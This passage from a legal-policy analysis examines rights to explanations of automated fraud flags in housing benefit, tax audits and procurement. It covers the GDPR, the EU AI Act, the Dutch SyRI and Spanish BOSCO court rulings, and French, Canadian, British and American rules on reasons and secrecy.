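Suppose a city's software stops a woman's housing benefit as soon as her claim scores above a threshold, and a caseworker opens the file three weeks later. The caseworker's review may make the final decision a human one, but the software suspended the benefit on its own. Losing three weeks of rent money affects her significantly, so Article 22 very probably applies to the suspension. The city would need a law that authorises automatic suspensions and contains the required safeguards, and she could demand an explanation now, without waiting for the AI Act.

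If a caseworker has to approve each suspension, whether a person has made the decision depends on what the caseworker knows. A caseworker who reads the claim, sees that the stated rent conflicts with the tenancy agreement and suspends payment for that reason has made a decision. If the caseworker sees only a score of 0.87, there is nothing else to base the approval on. An unexplained flag is therefore a legal risk for the office as well as a practical problem for the reviewer, because it makes it harder to show that a person made the decision.

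A city that kept paying while it checked the claim would face much less legal risk. Article 22 would then probably apply only if the review led to a refusal and the reviewer had relied heavily on the score.

Under the AI Act, this system would probably be high-risk, and the woman could use Article 86 even if a caseworker had genuinely approved the suspension. But the city may be able to wait until August 2030 to comply if it was already using the system before December 2027 and doesn't redesign it.

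### A tax return selected for audit

Suppose a tax authority's model selects a freelancer's return for review, and an inspector writes to ask for her receipts. She owes nothing more unless the inspector finds an error. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems probably don't apply, given recital 59, so the main question is whether selecting the return was an automated decision under the GDPR.

Lawyers in the Netherlands disagree about whether Article 22 covers automated risk selection. In March 2024, the state's legal adviser concluded that it could probably count as automated decision-making under that article. The government then consulted the data-protection authority, which replied in October that selection followed by a human check can fall outside the ban (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). *Rechtsbescherming tegen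 risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, an article published in a Dutch law journal in April 2025, reports that the authority attached five conditions to this. The article interprets SCHUFA to mean that whether the ban applies depends on how far the score affects what its recipient does or fails to do.

The authority's position seems sensible for a letter about receipts, which any taxpayer may have to answer, suspected or not. It is less convincing for an audit that lasts a year, or if the authority withholds a large refund in the meantime. In those cases the selection itself has consequences, much like the suspension of housing benefit.

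The Dutch government has tried to reconcile the positions. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, it accepted that after SCHUFA even preparatory steps can count as automated decisions, but denied that the data-protection authority reads the law less strictly than the CJEU. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), it also conceded that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (August 2025), the data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against the legal requirements, and asked to receive it by 1 December.

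If Article 22 does apply, the tax authority doesn't have to stop using the model. Recital 71 expressly allows for laws on tax-evasion monitoring, so parliament could authorise automated selection and set the safeguards. The dispute is largely about whether existing law already does this, and whether the freelancer has a right to be told why the model selected her.

The model also determines which returns no inspector will see. The Dutch tax authority processes those returns fully automatically. This is more clearly an automated decision than selecting the freelancer's return, but people seldom object when the authority accepts the figures they reported.

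### A tender sent to investigators

Suppose the software in the hospital example sends the tender for ultrasound scanners, with its four flags, to anti-corruption investigators. The GDPR gives the bidding companies no rights. It does cover information about the official who wrote the specification and the firms' directors, but sending investigators a file to read will seldom affect these people enough to trigger Article 22. Suspending the official because of the flags could trigger it.

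When police or prosecutors process the data to investigate a crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. The directive also restricts fully automated decisions, but it does not give people the GDPR's right to information about the logic involved. An official under criminal investigation may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation than CK had under the GDPR.

Annex III doesn't list public procurement, so scoring tenders doesn't by itself make a tool high-risk. A tool that police use to profile officials while detecting crime can be high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has also banned AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, and recital 42 excludes from this ban tools that analyse suspicious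 transactions for financial fraud by companies.

The hospital's four flags concern facts about a tender, so the ban shouldn't affect them. Software that rated officials' likelihood of taking bribes by their age, debts and family connections would be much more likely to be banned. Zero Trust would have been hard to classify, because it used both specific events and a map of officials' personal relationships.

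The company that submitted the lower bid may be the worst placed. If the hospital cancels the contract because of the flags, the company loses an €880,000 sale. It can't use the GDPR, and Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't help because the tool isn't high-risk, so the company would have to rely on procurement law and the general duty of public authorities to give reasons.

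## Duties to give reasons and the case for secrecy

In most countries, a public authority must state the facts and the law behind its decisions. This duty is much older than the laws on automated decisions. It applies whether a decision affects a person or a company, and whether the system behind it uses written rules or a neural network.

### What counts as a reason

According to *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* (Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues, 2024), the duty to give reasons requires a tax authority to state all the factual and legal grounds for its decision clearly and precisely. These grounds must be its real motives. Tax or trade secrecy sometimes lets the authority withhold particular facts.

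Suppose a city stops a woman's housing benefit. Its letter could explain this in three ways:

- "Your claim received a risk score of 0.87."
- "The main factors were a recent change of address (0.3) and a new bank account (0.2)."
- "Your landlord told us that your tenancy ended in March. We pay this benefit only for a home you live in."

She can't answer the first letter. She could agree with everything in the second and still be entitled to the money, because people are allowed to move house and change banks. She can answer the third by sending her new lease, and a court can check both the landlord's statement and the rule.

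The requirement to give the real reasons matters when software has flagged the case. The third letter is honest if the score led a caseworker to the file and the landlord's statement then persuaded them, but misleading if the caseworker had already stopped the benefit because of the score and looked for a reason afterwards. Górski and colleagues argue that an authority must explain the software's role even when a person made the decision.

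### Explanations of a tax-fraud model

Górski and colleagues compared common explanation methods with this duty, using a prototype fraud detector built with the Buenos Aires tax authority. The authority supplied 6,465 business turnover tax cases, 612 of them fraudulent. Each case consisted of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether labour costs were out of line with declared sales. The researchers used these cases to generate 1,300 artificial ones, on which they trained their models.

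Two lawyers on the team graded each explanation on how easily a taxpayer could understand it and how much it would help in contesting a decision. The team's lawyers had generally found the raw output incomprehensible, so their technical colleagues had to describe it in ordinary words. LIME did best of the post-hoc methods, but the researchers concluded that even it fell short of the minimum standard for direct use in tax decisions.

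For one taxpayer, the neural network estimated a 51% chance of fraud. LIME attributed this mainly to a mismatch between labour costs and net sales and to the taxpayer's filing of form F931, which indicates that a business has employees. An inspector could investigate the mismatch, but having employees is not a sign of fraud. In a logistic regression trained on the same data, filing the form lowered the odds of fraud by 21%. Each result may describe its model correctly, but the authority could not use either as a reason in a letter.

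The study also explains the odd tax counterfactual described earlier, in which under-reported work hours changed from 0 to 2. The researchers used 2 to mark missing data, not more under-reporting, so the model would have cleared the taxpayer partly because the authority knew less about them. This makes the calculation easier to understand, but the counterfactual is still no better as a reason.

The lawyers gave their highest grades to a list of if-then rules, which any taxpayer could understand, but it was also the least accurate model. In a typical test, it wrongly flagged 132 of 150 honest taxpayers. Its last rule, which no tax office could defend in court, assigned a 98.1% probability of fraud to anyone who met none of the earlier conditions.

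The authority labelled a case as fraud if the declared tax base differed from the assessed amount by more than 10% over a quarter. A bookkeeping mistake can cause such a difference, so even a model that predicted the label perfectly would not establish the deceit that fraud legally requires.

In this small study, only two people graded the explanations, and they didn't assess whether the explanations were faithful. The neural network was right in 66% of test cases, while calling everyone honest would have been right in 77%. A better model might produce more sensible factors, but the authority would still have to connect them to evidence and a legal rule.

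### A secret risk model in a Dutch court

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of data from different agencies. It gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and recorded a possible hit when the total exceeded a cut-off. Analysts removed apparent false positives, then sent risk reports on the remaining people to the agencies.

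Civil society groups challenged the law behind SyRI. The government refused to show the Hague District Court (2020) the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The government also said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. The court said it could not check this.

The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference must be necessary and fairly balanced against its purpose. The court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some interference, and it didn't require proof in advance that SyRI worked. But it found the balance unfair. Its press summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

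People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report when nobody would tell them how the system had produced it. They might not even know the report existed, though the authorities could keep it for two years. Outsiders could not test the model for bias either, and the government had used it only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. The analysts' check for false positives did not solve these problems, because the final selection was secret too.

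The court did not ban secret models or order the government to publish this one. It objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to make up for it. A new law might therefore keep some indicators secret if an independent body could examine them. The court also criticised the amount of data and the lack of independent review before each project. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

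### Algorithms that a French authority cannot explain

In 2018, France passed a data-protection law that let public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it, and the constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld this part subject to strict conditions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018).

The authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval can't be the only basis for a decision. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, used the same wording about explanations. Its sponsors wanted to stop authorities from making automated decisions with algorithms they no longer controlled and could not explain, such as those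 based on deep learning.

Another condition bars an authority from basing a decision on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, such as the methods used to detect offences. A French benefits office may therefore use a secret fraud model to pick files for a caseworker, but it can't let that model refuse benefits by itself. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, this protection is weak if the caseworker approves refusals without really examining the files.

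### Canada's duties by impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments and applies even if a person makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists fraud scoring of a financial transaction as an example of what the directive covers, and counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The guide also includes systems based on hand-written rules if they replace or assist an official's judgement, so Michigan's logic trees would probably have qualified.

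A department first completes the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four levels. At level I, where effects are small and easy to reverse, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must give people a meaningful explanation in plain language whenever it denies them a benefit or service or takes regulatory action against them.

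People whom a reviewer clears have no right to an individual explanation, as with Article 86 of the AI Act. The Directive doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, so it doesn't cover the country's main tax audits.

The Directive is more useful to auditors. A department that buys a system must keep the right to inspect and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside experts do so, so a supplier can't use trade secrecy to refuse this access. But the Directive is an internal government policy, and a claimant can't rely on it in the same way as a statute.

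The Government of Canada amended the Directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and transparency, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The government's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still tells departments to consult the Directive before they adopt AI.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's limits on automated decisions by replacing the general restriction inherited from the GDPR. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation may make most kinds of significant decision by software alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision still counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

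Benefit claimants also have an older right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal against, as an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out. If DWP can't explain a decision, a claimant may be able to challenge it because the reasons given were inadequate. The department must also consider equality when it designs its methods, and would struggle to prove that it had done so for a model it can't explain.

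However, the right to a written explanation depends on the right of appeal. Claimants cannot appeal against being selected for review, and they generally cannot appeal against a suspension of payments. Someone who has no income while DWP reviews their claim may therefore have a weaker right to reasons than someone whose claim DWP has finally refused.

Government departments must describe their algorithmic tools in a public register. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports that the register had 125 entries in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 11 mentioned fraud in February, and the department responsible admitted that some tools were missing. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that keeps its own list, knew of nine automated tools in welfare in September 2025, according to Counsel. It rated six as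 "low transparency" and three as "medium".

Even 11 probably overstates how many fraud-flagging systems the register covers. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* has an entry, but the tool only uses a language model to draft lists of ways someone might defraud a government scheme, and doesn't flag anyone. The entry is detailed enough to specify the model and the number of users (143), which shows that departments can write full descriptions, at least of tools that don't flag people.

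### American federal policy

American law has long required federal agencies to briefly state their reasons when they deny a written request, unless the reasons are obvious. The White House's Office of Management and Budget added rules for AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced a stricter 2024 memorandum.

The memorandum's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights or access to government services. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using such systems. They must test a system before use, monitor it, train its operators, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must also publish an inventory of their AI uses.

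As in Europe, whether a fraud flag counts as a principal basis may depend on whether it only starts a review or also stops payments. The policy does not require an agency to give the reasoning behind each flag.

### Why agencies keep their methods secret

Agencies have good grounds for keeping some details of their checks and investigations secret. If a bank announced that it reviews every transfer above £500 to a new payee, thieves would send £490. Investigators also need time to secure evidence, because an official who learns that a tender is under investigation may delete the emails about it.

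In money laundering cases, the law requires some secrecy. American banks may not tell a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious. In Britain, a bank employee who tips off a customer about a report in a way likely to harm an investigation can go to prison. These bans protect the report and the investigation but don't make every fact about the account secret, so a bank can generally still ask a café owner where the cash came from as part of its normal checks.

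There is evidence that people exploit a published formula. Colombia gave households a poverty score based on a questionnaire, and those below a threshold could receive benefits. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that an unnaturally large number of households began to score just below the threshold at about the time local officials received the formula. The pattern was stronger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests politicians were buying support.

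The Colombian case supports keeping exact weights and thresholds from people who can alter the data. It is weaker evidence against explaining a decision to a claimant, because officials seem to have done the manipulating and the score determined eligibility for benefits rather than flagging fraud.

Secrecy also protects a simple rule less than agencies may hope. Suppose a thief knows only that the bank stops transfers above some amount between £0 and £1,024. The thief can find the limit to within £1 in ten transfers by trying £512 first and then halving the remaining range each time. The bank doesn't have to give a reason, because each result shows whether the limit is above or below the amount tried. A model that combines a hundred facts is much harder to work out this way, and a bank can make this harder still by reviewing some payments at random.

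Disclosing some indicators helps fraudsters more than disclosing others. A known £500 limit is easy to avoid. But if a benefits office announces that it compares claims with employers' payrolls, a claimant with undeclared wages can avoid detection only by declaring them, giving up the job or getting paid in cash. Some will choose cash, but the announcement may stop others from committing the fraud.

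### Reasons without the selection rules

An authority can often explain its decision without disclosing how it selected the case. The letter about the housing-benefit tenancy gives the woman everything she needs to respond without disclosing whether the software flagged her address, her bank account or both. If the authority has no reason apart from the score, its lack of evidence for the decision is a bigger problem than secrecy.

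This reply is convincing for final decisions on individual cases, but less so for suspensions, where the authority may have only the flag so far. Even then, it could write "we need to confirm your current address" without giving the threshold. If naming the subject would let someone destroy evidence, the authority could delay the explanation until it has secured the records. Refusing permanently to explain would need a much stronger justification.

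Giving each person reasons for a decision also can't reveal unfair selection. If a city's software sent caseworkers only to tenants with foreign names, every refused claimant might still have an expired tenancy. Each refusal letter would then be correct, but honest tenants with foreign names would face more checks than their neighbours. Someone has to examine the selection rules to find this, even if the public never sees them.

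### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spain's Supreme Court went further towards disclosure in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. This government software checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, and Civio had found that it was refusing people who qualified. The government had refused to share the code, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts had agreed.

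The ruling matters because the code determines how the public rules are applied. If the regulation entitles a widow to the discount but the program has no option for her pension, people can find the mistake only from the program's behaviour or its code. Most applicants couldn't read the code, but a group like Civio can find an error that affects thousands of them.

BOSCO is a weaker precedent for fraud detection. Its eligibility rules were already public, so the code gives an applicant little more to exploit. A fraud model's indicators are usually not public, and a government would argue that publishing them would help people evade checks. A court would have to decide whether that danger is real for each part of the model, or whether an independent examination would be enough.

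### Who can receive what

An authority can give different people different parts of the explanation. No law discussed here sets out the whole arrangement, but the following division would respect most of the reasons for secrecy:

| Recipient | What they should receive | What the authority can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Specific facts to check, and how often such flags are wrong | The score, if seeing it would encourage deference |
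| Person flagged | The facts and law behind any harmful decision, the software's role, and how to respond | Weights and thresholds; for a limited time, details that would endanger an investigation |
| Auditor | The model, its data and logs, and the results of random checks | Nothing relevant, though the auditor must keep it confidential |
| Court | The evidence and reasons, and the model if its selection is in dispute | Nothing needed to decide the case, though the judge may restrict who else sees it |
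| Public | The system's purpose, types of data, number of flags, and error rates for different groups | Indicators and thresholds that fraudsters could cheaply avoid |

The person's row has to be narrower for a suspicious activity report, because the bank can't reveal it.

Górski and colleagues expect that a judge would need an expert to interpret a technical explanation of the model. Restricted access also creates a fairness problem if the judge and the authority see evidence that the accused person can't answer. The judge could reduce this problem by letting an independent expert test the model and give both sides the results, such as whether removing nationality would have changed the flag.

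An auditor's independence matters more when an authority keeps more from the public. SyRI had an advisory group that examined proposed projects, but the Hague District Court noted that its advice was not binding and that its members came from bodies with their own interest in fighting fraud. Even an auditor with full access doesn't make up for secrecy if the auditor works for the agency that wants the project or has no power to stop it.
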